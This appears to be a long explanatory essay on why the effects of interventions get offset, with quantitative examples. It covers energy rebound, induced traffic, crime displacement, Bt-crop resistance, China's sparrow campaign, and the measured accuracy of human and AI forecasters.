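Racing drivers may fully offset the effect of safety improvements. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers win by going faster, so they have far more to gain from taking extra risks in a safer car than a commuter in traffic does.

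### Efficient machines and extra use

Energy economists have measured a similar response more precisely. An efficient machine costs less to run, so people use it more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy savings lost to that extra use. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if its owner runs it more and uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10%.

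The size of the rebound depends mainly on the price elasticity of use, which measures how strongly use responds to its cost. Suppose a car's fuel efficiency doubles, so each kilometre costs half as much, and the elasticity is 0.3. Driving grows by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. The car then uses 1.23 ÷ 2, or 62%, of the fuel it used before. Fuel use falls by 38% instead of 50%, so 12 of the expected 50 points are lost, and the rebound is 23%. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor g and the elasticity is η,

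rebound = (g^η − 1) ÷ (g − 1).

For small improvements, the rebound is almost equal to the elasticity η, so economists often quote η as the rebound. For a 10% improvement with an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives 29%. With an elasticity of 1, the rebound is 100% whatever the improvement. Above 1, total energy use rises, which economists call backfire.

Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the most reliable estimates for driving and household electricity in rich countries. The elasticities were generally between 0.05 and 0.40, and most implied a rebound of 5 to 25%. They also varied a good deal over time. One US study estimated the elasticity of petrol demand at 0.21 to 0.34 in the late 1970s and at 0.034 to 0.077 in 2001–2006. A planner who used the older estimate in 2005 would have overestimated the rebound several times over.

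Other effects add to the rebound. Drivers may spend the money they save on fuel on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. If many people buy less fuel, its price also falls, and others buy more. The share of the saving lost through this price fall is roughly

elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply).

When greater efficiency lowers fuel prices, people use more fuel, which offsets part of the energy saved. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the share offset is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%. This share is always below 100%, so lower fuel prices alone can't cause backfire, a net increase in energy use. Efficiency might also speed up economic growth, which would raise energy use further, but researchers can't measure by how much because they have no second world economy without the improvement for comparison. Gillingham and colleagues judge,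 subjectively by their own account, that the total rebound will usually not exceed 60% of the energy saved. They found little support for backfire, although the English economist William Stanley Jevons suggested as early as 1865 that efficiency could increase industrial energy use.

### Mexico's refrigerators and air conditioners

The rebound can differ between two appliances in the same house. From 2009 to 2012, the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared the households' electricity bills before and after. New refrigerators cut electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of the predicted saving, while new air conditioners increased it.

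In an earlier version of the study, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012) explained the contrast between refrigerators and air conditioners. Most people leave a refrigerator on all day, so they can't run a new one for longer. It also has few substitutes, since a household without one has to change its whole diet. Air conditioning competes with fans, shade and going out, and a family that could afford to run the old unit only on the hottest afternoons can also run a new one on warm evenings if it costs less to run. The increase in electricity use was largest in summer, which fits this explanation.

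Use of the refrigerators hardly changed, so other things must explain most of their shortfall in energy savings. Many people bought larger models or ones with extra features such as ice dispensers, and many of the old refrigerators probably worked badly or not at all, so scrapping them saved little electricity. The programme required old appliances to be working but allowed new refrigerators to be up to two cubic feet larger. A World Bank study had predicted savings of 482 kilowatt-hours a year for each replacement. A reviewer could have checked that figure before the launch by metering a few hundred old refrigerators and asking their owners which models they wanted.

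Households also benefited from the extra electricity, since running an air conditioner for longer keeps a family cooler. Gillingham and colleagues argue that a rebound is usually a benefit of an efficiency policy unless the energy causes severe harm to others, for instance through pollution. A reviewer should therefore judge the rebound against the plan's aim. It is a loss if the aim is lower emissions, but part of the success if the aim is comfort at a lower cost.

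### New roads and new traffic

Extra traffic can cancel the whole benefit of widening a road. When a road gets faster, people who used to travel early, take the train or stay at home start to drive on it at rush hour. Others make longer trips, and over the years some move to houses that the road has made convenient. Transport planners call this added driving induced traffic.

Suppose the city's plan widens the bridge from four lanes to six. If traffic stayed the same, each lane would carry a third fewer cars. If traffic grows in proportion to the square root of capacity, an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by 22% and each lane carries only 18% fewer cars. The added traffic then offsets about 45% of the reduction. If the elasticity is 1, traffic rises by 50% and the lanes are as crowded as before.

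In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner estimated this elasticity by comparing US metropolitan areas. They found that the distance people drove rose roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, so building more highway did not relieve congestion. This result may not hold for a single road or bridge, but a council that wants to shorten queues would need local evidence to assume an offset much below 100%.

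The offset is so large because the queue was deterring many people who would have driven if the trip had been quicker. They can easily start driving, and they keep coming until the trip is nearly as slow as before. The wider bridge still lets more people travel, which may be worth its cost, but it doesn't shorten the commute as the plan forecast. The charge on cars entering the centre can shorten it, because the charge deters drivers whom the queue would otherwise have deterred.

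### Crime that moves

When police concentrate on one place, offenders can go elsewhere, choose another time, or switch to a different target, method or crime. Criminologists call this displacement. They usually look for it by comparing crime in the policed area, the surrounding streets, and similar areas far enough away to be unaffected.

Suppose police add patrols to a district that had 200 burglaries a year, and the number falls to 140. In distant comparison areas burglaries fall by 10%, so the district would probably have had 180 without the patrols, which means they prevented about 40 there. Burglaries in the surrounding streets fall from 300 to 282, but a 10% fall would have left 270. The 12 extra burglaries suggest that burglars shifted 30% of those 40 to the surrounding streets.

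If the surrounding streets had recorded 258 burglaries instead, the same calculation would show that the patrols had prevented 12 more there. This can happen when offenders don't know exactly where the patrols stop, or when the same few people were responsible for burglaries in both places. A yearly count of around 270 commonly varies by about 16 either way by chance, so a single trial of this size can't show whether crime moved or the benefit spread. Researchers need to combine the results of many trials to find out.

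Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) reviewed evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in particular places. Crime moved elsewhere in only a minority of the comparisons, and benefits spread to nearby places about as often. Where crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area. Such studies are better at detecting crime that moves to the next street than crime that moves across the city or is replaced by fraud, so they may miss some displacement.

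The review also shows that a planner can get even the direction of a side effect wrong. People who worry only about displacement expect the surrounding streets to get worse, and would overlook that they improve about as often.

### Estimating an offset before approving a plan

In most of these cases the offset was partial, because people eventually had no reason to adjust further. A household that is already cool enough doesn't run its air conditioner more, and a driver who feels safer still has to keep to the speed of the car in front. An insect population, by contrast, keeps evolving resistance as long as the spray kills some of its members. Offsets come close to 100% when many people want more of something, the intervention removes the main obstacle, and responding is easy. Reducing queues on city roads meets all of these conditions, but making refrigerators more efficient meets hardly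 any.

A reviewer can start by calculating how strongly people would have to respond to cancel an intervention's benefit, then ask whether such a response is plausible. For seat belts, accidents would have to rise by 65%, which would be an extraordinary change in driving. For a wider bridge, traffic would only have to grow as much as Duranton and Turner found it did on highways.

To estimate the likely offset, the reviewer can ask who gains from adapting, how much money or effort it takes and how quickly they can do it. Suppose the council expects its charge of £8 a day to keep 6,000 cars out of the centre. Some drivers will park just outside the zone and walk in, which moves the traffic to other people's streets. If a survey shows that 1,500 of the 6,000 drivers work within ten minutes' walk of the boundary, those drivers gain most, because they save £8 for twenty minutes' walking. Most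 of the others would have to walk much further. If the streets outside the zone have only 900 free parking spaces, at most 900 of the cars can park there at once, so parking at the edge offsets at most about 15% of the expected reduction. The council can lower this further by issuing residents' permits. It would also have to check other ways of avoiding the charge, such as arriving before it starts each morning.

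A trial shows only the adaptation that happens while it runs. Drivers find the free parking spaces within days, so a three-month trial would show how many use them. Gillingham and colleagues say people respond to fuel prices more slowly, first changing their trips and routes, later their cars, and eventually where they live and work. The long-run response is probably larger than the short-run one, but they consider the available long-run estimates less reliable. A trial of a wider road or a new charge therefore tends to underestimate the final offset. The reviewer should treat the measured figure as a minimum and ask the planner for evidence from places that made a similar change at least ten years ago.

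## Ecological and evolutionary responses to interventions

People usually offset only part of an intervention's benefit, but insects that evolve resistance can cancel all of it. Planners can often predict resistance, though, and estimate roughly when it will emerge.

Suppose that one copy in a million of some gene in a pest population protects the insect that carries it, and that each generation of spraying multiplies the odds of the resistant version by 1.5. (The odds are the number of resistant copies divided by the number of ordinary ones.) After n generations the odds are

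0.000001 × 1.5ⁿ

Suppose a pest population has one resistant copy of a gene for every million susceptible copies, and spraying multiplies that ratio by 1.5 each generation. Half the copies are resistant after ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.5), or about 34, generations. After 20 generations only one copy in 300 is resistant, and farmers notice nothing. After 30 generations it is one in six, and after 40 more than nine in ten. If the pest has five generations a year, the spray would work throughout a four-year trial and fail about three years later.

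If the resistant gene was ten times rarer at the start than estimated, half the copies become resistant only about six generations later (ln(10) ÷ ln(1.5)). The horizon formula for chaotic systems contains the same logarithm, which is why much better measurements extend the horizon only slightly. An error in the growth factor matters more. If the odds of resistance grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation instead of 1.5, half the copies are resistant after 53 generations instead of 34.

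### Refuges for susceptible insects

Since 1996 farmers have planted Bt crops, which are engineered with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* to make proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles. Pests could be expected to evolve resistance, as they had to earlier insecticides. According to *Rapid Adaptation and Interspecific Introgression in the North American Crop Pest*, the corn earworm, a moth whose caterpillars also eat cotton, was resistant to DDT by the 1960s, methyl parathion by the 1970s and several pyrethroids by the 1990s and 2000s. According to Tabashnik (2025) in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, modellers warned in 1997 that pests could evolve resistance to Bt crops in as few as three years.

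The main defence is a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive. It works best when resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the gene to survive on the Bt crop. While the gene is rare, the few survivors nearly always mate with susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring carry only one copy, so the crop kills them.

Let p be the share of gene copies that are resistant and f the share of insects that grow up in the refuge. If all the adults mate at random and the Bt crop kills every insect with fewer than two resistant copies, the odds of the resistant gene grow each generation by a factor of

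1 + p · (1 − f)/f

With a 5% refuge, a resistance gene that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand becomes only 1.9% more common per generation at first, and takes about 58 generations to reach a frequency of one half. With a 20% refuge, this takes about 257 generations, or about 50 years at five generations a year. Without a refuge, only insects with two copies of the gene survive, so the next generation is entirely resistant unless the pest dies out.

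This result depends mostly on two assumptions: that survival requires two copies of the gene, and how common the gene is at the start. If one copy were enough, the gene would reach a frequency of 50% in about three generations with the 5% refuge and six with the 20% refuge. The starting frequency matters far more than it did for the spray. With a 5% refuge, a gene that is ten times rarer takes about nine times as long to spread, so a planner who relies on a refuge gets a long delay but can't predict when it will end.

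### The record of Bt crops

Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) give the fullest count in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, using monitoring data on 24 pest species from the first 25 years of Bt crops. Each of their 73 cases is the response of one species in one country to one Bt protein. They call resistance practical when more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In 17 other cases the insects had become genetically less susceptible but the crop still worked, and in the remaining 30 they had not become less susceptible. By August 2024 Tabashnik had counted 30 cases of practical resistance among 80.

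An earlier review by Tabashnik and Carrière (2017) found 16 such cases. The Genetic Literacy Project (2017) reported that resistance took just over five years on average in those cases. That average leaves out the populations that were still susceptible, so a planner who used it to estimate how long a new crop would stay effective would be too pessimistic.

The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, gives the best evidence that planning made a difference, because the same insect met Bt cotton in three countries:

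- Indian farmers planted few refuges, and the insect resisted both proteins in their cotton in less than ten years.
- In China resistance to the first protein rose while refuges were scarce, then fell when they became more abundant.
- US growers planted refuges for ten years, then released 11.4 billion sterile moths over nine seasons, so that any resistant survivor would probably mate without offspring. The government declared the pest eradicated in 2018.

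The fall in China is especially informative because it happened within one country. Resistant insects often do worse than others on ordinary plants, so the resistance gene can become rarer where there is enough ordinary cotton. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, found that practical resistance tends to evolve where this disadvantage is small and resistant insects survive well on the Bt crop.

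Bt cotton did not kill the main bollworms in Australia or the United States reliably enough for the ideal version of the refuge strategy. Australia required a 70% refuge for its first Bt cotton, while the United States required at least 4%. If one copy of a resistance gene were enough for an insect to survive, the gene's odds could grow each generation by a factor of up to 1.4 with the larger refuge and up to 25 with the smaller. The US pest, the corn earworm, was resistant by 2002. Australia's pests, which are related species, were still susceptible after two changes of product. But Australia also replaced its one-protein cotton promptly when the two-protein kind arrived. US farmers grew both for eight years, which let insects adapt to the proteins one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the refuges.

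Planners have been less successful at predicting the form that resistance takes. Laboratories breed resistant insects to find out which genes to monitor. *Genetic mutations linked to field‐evolved Cry1Fa-resistance in the European corn borer* found that this method had pointed to the right genes in that species, though not always to the exact mutations. The method failed for the corn earworm. *Mismatch between lab-generated and field-evolved resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (2024) compared the genomes of 937 moths from 17 sites in the southern United States and found no link between resistance in the field and 20 genes that earlier work had implicated. Resistant moths tended instead to carry extra copies of a cluster of digestive-enzyme genes, but some resistant samples lacked the extra copies and one susceptible sample had them. A machine-learning model trained on the mutations known from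 laboratories would probably have pointed to the wrong genes too.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Evolution changes the species that a plan targets, but the plan can also change the numbers of other species that eat the target, feed it or compete with it. Sealers brought cats, rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, in the nineteenth century. The cats killed seabirds, so wildlife managers removed the last of them by 2000. The cats had also been eating rabbits, and rabbit numbers rose rapidly between 2001 and 2005. The managers later had to eradicate the rabbits, rats and mice as well.

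Ecologists have disputed how much of the surge in rabbits was due to the removal of the cats, the usual explanation. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a study of the island's albatrosses, gives several other causes: a rabbit virus that had become less effective, a warmer climate, and twenty years of regrowth in the plants that rabbits eat. Cats alone had evidently not kept the rabbits down in earlier years. The island had about 300,000 rabbits in 1977, when it still had cats, and 30,000 or fewer by the late 1980s, after managers had released the virus.

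The surge alone cannot settle the dispute, because removing the cats and the virus killing fewer rabbits can produce the same growth. Suppose, using invented figures, that rabbits would triple every year if nothing killed them, the virus kills half, and cats kill a third of the rest. The population then stays level, since 3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1. Without the cats it grows by half each year, and 30,000 rabbits become about 230,000 in five years. It grows just as fast if the cats stay and the virus kills only a quarter. Evidence about the virus could distinguish the two explanations.

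Removing cats from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, risked a similar side effect, because cats eat rats and both threaten the red-tailed tropicbird. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* considered the two predators together before managers had finished removing the cats. If cats took 200 chicks a year and rats 100, for example, removing the cats would help the birds unless rats then took more than 300. A reviewer could compare that threshold with changes in rat predation on other islands.

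Some of these chains of effects are predictable. Ecologists expected that removing rats from Hawadax Island in Alaska would bring back shorebirds, which would eat the small animals on the rocks and so let seaweed spread. Eleven years after the removal, *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery* reported that this had happened. However, islands have short food chains. In larger food webs, even the direction of an effect can be uncertain.

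### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government began a campaign against four pests: flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. It included sparrows because they eat grain. Citizens destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep them flying until they dropped, killing about two billion sparrows in two years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect on harvests.

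Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young mostly on insects, including pests of rice and wheat. There were no county-level counts of sparrows, so the researchers used ecological models to estimate how well each county suited them, and compared harvests before and after the campaign. Before the campaign, suitability was unrelated to farm output. Afterwards, each additional standard deviation of suitability was associated with a further fall of 5.3% in rice yields and 8.7% in wheat yields. Sweet potato harvests increased more in the counties that suited sparrows, as sweet potatoes grow underground and suffer less from these insects. This pattern is hard to explain by the political upheaval of the same years, though farmers' switch to sweet potatoes also contributed to it.

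Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields during the 1959–1961 famine to the killing of sparrows, along with nearly two million of the 16.5 to 45 million deaths that historians estimate. These totals are less certain than the comparison between counties, which measures only how much worse some counties did than others. If insects flew between counties, the comparison would understate the damage. The government made matters worse by raising grain quotas in the counties that had lost the most sparrows, apparently because it expected larger harvests there.

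Biologists had warned against the campaign. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Mao Zedong that Frederick the Great had tried to wipe out Prussia's sparrows in 1744. Zhu said outbreaks of insects followed and Frederick had to import birds. He asked for more research before a decision. The Academy sent Mao a report on the sparrow's diet in November 1959, and he ended the killing the following March. By 1965 rice and wheat yields had returned to their original levels, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute.

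### How far ahead ecologists can forecast

Ecologists have also measured limits on forecasts of animal and plant numbers. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) call the predictability horizon of such forecasts the ecological forecast horizon, and measure it in distance as well as time. Within 30 generations, their forecasts for a simple chaotic model of one population bore almost no relation to the simulated truth. Chance variation in births and deaths shortened the horizon sharply, however well the forecaster knew the starting numbers.

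A laboratory tank of Baltic plankton gave a similar result over about eight years and 690 samples. A neural network predicted the groups well for a short time, but nobody could predict them beyond 15 to 30 days. Totals can be easier to predict. Petchey and colleagues simulated competing species that evolved, then forecast them with a model that left evolution out. They could predict the combined weight of all the species further ahead than the number of any one. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, found the same contrast in another model, where individual species rose and fell chaotically while the overall mix of rare and common ones stayed steady.

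Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, found evidence of chaos in about a third of 172 records of wild populations. Chaos had long seemed rare, and one review had found it in only one of 634 records. Earlier studies had mostly fitted models in which a population depends only on its own last value, so the effects of other species looked like noise. When Rogers and colleagues limited their method in the same way, the share fell below 10%. In simulations, their method missed 29% of chaotic series and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, so a third may be too low. But many of the records came from the same places, and if each place counts once, about a fifth were chaotic.

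Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals. Forecast errors also grew more slowly in larger species, at a rate roughly proportional to body mass to the power −1/6, so the population of an animal a million times heavier could be forecast about ten times further ahead. For many insect pests, a planner may be able to predict roughly when resistance will arrive but not how many insects there will be in a particular summer.

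### Foreseeable failures and real surprises

*Ecological surprise* defines a surprise as a gap between what people expected of nature and what it did. By this definition, the insect outbreaks of 1959 surprised the Chinese government but not Zhu Xi. Somebody had forecast many of the disasters that people describe as surprises. Doak and colleagues (2008) argue in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* that surprises are so common that better statistics will not remove them. They recommend caution and management that adjusts as results come in.

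An investigator can judge whether a failure was foreseeable by looking for a warning that was written before the event and names the mechanism. Such a warning proves little by itself, because someone objects to most large plans. It is stronger evidence if the same mechanism had already caused harm elsewhere and a test could have checked it in time. Zhu's warning meets all of these conditions. The report that changed Mao's mind relied on evidence about what sparrows eat and on foreign research, and biologists could have gathered much the same evidence before the campaign. The shortage of refuges in India was also a foreseeable mistake, because the theory behind refuges had already been published.

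If nobody warned of a harmful side effect, an investigator can redo the forecast using only what people knew at the time, varying each unknown quantity over its plausible range. Peter Yodzis varied the unknowns this way in simulated food webs in the 1980s, as Petchey and colleagues describe. He called the direction of an effect predictable only if at least 95% of the runs agreed on it, and many effects failed this test. If a plan's harmful side effect also fails the test, it is unfair to blame the planner for not predicting it, but the planner should still have reported that its direction was unknown.

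Some parts of a failure can be foreseeable when others are not. Managers on Macquarie Island could have foreseen that removing cats might let rabbits increase, but probably not by how much, which depended on the virus and the weather. Corn earworm resistance was expected, but researchers who had looked for its genetic basis missed it.

Before approving a plan to remove or add a species, a reviewer can ask what that species eats, what eats it and what competes with it. The reviewer can also have specialists who did not write the plan record their objections. Each objection should come with a test and the time the test needs. A trial that protected some crops from sparrows in winter would have shown only the grain saved, because the birds mostly eat insects in spring and summer. A trial in a few counties over two full years would have had a fair chance of revealing the increase in insects,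 though sparrows elsewhere would have eaten some grain in the meantime.

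## Measured accuracy of forecasts about human affairs

Researchers can score forecasts about politics, economies and people's lives only when the forecaster has committed to a precise question, a date and a number. Few forecasters do this, and hardly anyone has kept score for more than five years.

For yes-or-no events, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Comparing a forecaster's score with the baseline's gives the forecast skill.

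### Borders and nuclear weapons

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political specialists in the late twentieth century, mostly for events one, three or five years ahead, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The specialists struggled to forecast their own subjects better than specialists from other fields did. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

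Many people took this to mean that experts forecast no better than chance, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Accuracy fell with lead time, at rates that varied with the region, the period and what was being forecast, but the project had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years.

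A few longer forecasts from the same project came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters judged a similar list, along with 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. The researchers compared their answers with a base-rate forecast, which gave every case a probability equal to the share of all cases that changed. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that share in advance.

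| Questions | Years ahead | Share that changed | Brier score: base-rate forecast | Brier score: experts | Brier score: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
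| Borders and secession | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts' forecasts had about two-thirds less error than the baseline at 10 years and half as much at 25. Only Pakistan, on the 1997 list, changed its nuclear status within five years, so there was almost nothing to predict over that period. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to candidates that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the others. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, and both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth less at 25.

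Some skill therefore lasted 25 years, but the evidence for it is thin. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and the significance tests count one country at three lead times as three separate cases. A nuclear war could also have reversed the ranking. The nuclear experts thought one less likely than the others did, so they scored better when none happened, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

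The researchers also fitted a curve to the three lead times and projected that border forecasts would become no better than a coin toss just after 50 years. But a coin toss is easy to beat when events are this rare. Compared with the base-rate forecast, the border forecasters had lost most of their skill by a lead time of 25 years.

Reviewers can borrow one of the study's consistency checks. If an event has a probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over n periods is

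1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a constant rate, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Forecasters in the study tended to raise their estimates by less than this. If the city's traffic plan gives a 10% chance that the bus company will fail in the first two years and the same chance that it will fail within ten, the planners should explain why the risk disappears after the second year. If the risk stayed constant, the ten-year figure would be 41%.

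Later forecasting tournaments focused on shorter lead times. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in one such tournament knew more about politics, thought more open-mindedly and updated their forecasts more often than the rest. Tetlock and colleagues cite research suggesting that training improves accuracy by 8 to 12%, and that selecting superforecasters, people who do consistently well in these tournaments, improves it by 25 to 40%, but only for short-range questions.

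### Recessions

Economists have a longer record of published forecasts. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared the average growth forecast of private economists and the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

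| Date of forecast | Recessions missed by private economists | Recessions missed by the IMF | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (private economists, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 0.41 |

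The IMF also did badly in a wider group of countries. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported an analysis of IMF forecasts since 1988, which found that the IMF was forecasting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they happened.

Counting missed recessions makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose all the information available in April suggests that a country's economy will grow about 3% next year, give or take 2.5 points. The chance of a recession is then about 12%, but the best single forecast is still 3%. A forecaster who publishes 3% every time will miss every recession without making an avoidable mistake. A fairer test is how often the recessions they forecast happened. Private economists forecast 13 recessions in April of the year before, and five of them happened (38%), which is about three times the normal rate. Of the 151 recessions they forecast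 in October of the year itself, 118 happened. Economists had some information about recessions more than a year ahead, but far too little to identify most of them.

Forecasters also used their information slowly. An and colleagues found that they revised their figures in small steps in the same direction, so one downward revision was a sign that another would follow. Forecasters missed booms in a similar way, and their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. An and colleagues could not settle whether forecasters lacked information or had too little to gain from an unusual forecast, but they thought the evidence pointed somewhat towards a lack of information.

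### Children's lives

Predicting one person's future is harder still, even with rich data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They used survey data from birth to age nine, drawn from a long-running study of thousands of families in 20 US cities who had a child around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, found that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

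To predict grades, each team had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best forecast had a skill of 0.19, measured against predicting the average grade for every child. Its squared error was 81% of that baseline's, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller.

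The scores for different outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes were more common than others. Layoffs affected 21% of families and evictions 6%. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the simple benchmark also worked better for some outcomes than for others.

As with the weather, averages are much easier to forecast than individual cases. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm scored 0.013 when predicting how long individual people would live, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. An insurer can use the same data to forecast the average lifespan of many customers well.

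### AI forecasters

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from regularly updated data. The answers aren't known when the questions appear, so a model can't have learned them in training. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best of 17 language models on a sample of 200 questions.

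By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which implied that they would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had caught up. A test of whether Cassi AI's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The gap between them could easily have arisen by chance, but the test can't show that they are equally accurate.

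Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered questions only once, in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new ones. The institute has to adjust for this difference statistically, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is valid.

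AI systems may also be copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the results of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 with the market prices they had been given, using settled market questions. Of those with enough questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none, human or AI, beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would have seemed to beat the price at the usual 5% threshold even if all had been exactly as good as it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating it.

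Professional forecasters stayed ahead of bots for longer in tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 against them in the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, where 0 means equal accuracy. The margins of error are wide enough that the gap may not have grown. The professionals still rank above every individual bot on the latest Metaculus leaderboard.

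None of these scores separates short lead times from long ones, so they don't show whether AI systems do better or worse relative to people further ahead. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to test this by asking for a forecast on each data question at eight lead times, from seven days to ten years. The superforecasters' answers for up to a year ahead can now be scored, so researchers can make the comparison over that range. Their three-year forecasts can't be scored until 2027 and their ten-year ones until 2034, so the benchmark can't yet show whether an AI advantage shrinks, holds or grows beyond a year.

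The closest long-range evidence compares experts' forecasts with those of non-experts. In the 25-year study, the nuclear experts' lead was 0.01 at 5 years and 0.03 at both 10 and 25 years, so it had not begun to shrink. Experts had no lead at any point in forecasts about borders. Any lead must disappear once an event is unpredictable for everyone, but these data don't show when that happens.

### Why the long-range record is hard to read

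Evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce because researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and old forecasts often can't be checked when the date arrives. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes many as too vague to judge. Others depend on figures that nobody collects reliably any more. One of its examples, an unusually precise forecast from 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly and governments count it regularly, so this success is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of wars or inventions are.

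Question writers also choose questions they will be able to settle. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked slow-moving subjects in which between 5 and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. They left out fast-moving questions, such as who will be president in 25 years, and countries like Iceland that were very unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries and everyone had correctly given the added countries a zero probability, the average error would have fallen by about nine-tenths. The forecasters would have looked far more accurate, but their skill relative to a forecast of no change would have stayed the same.

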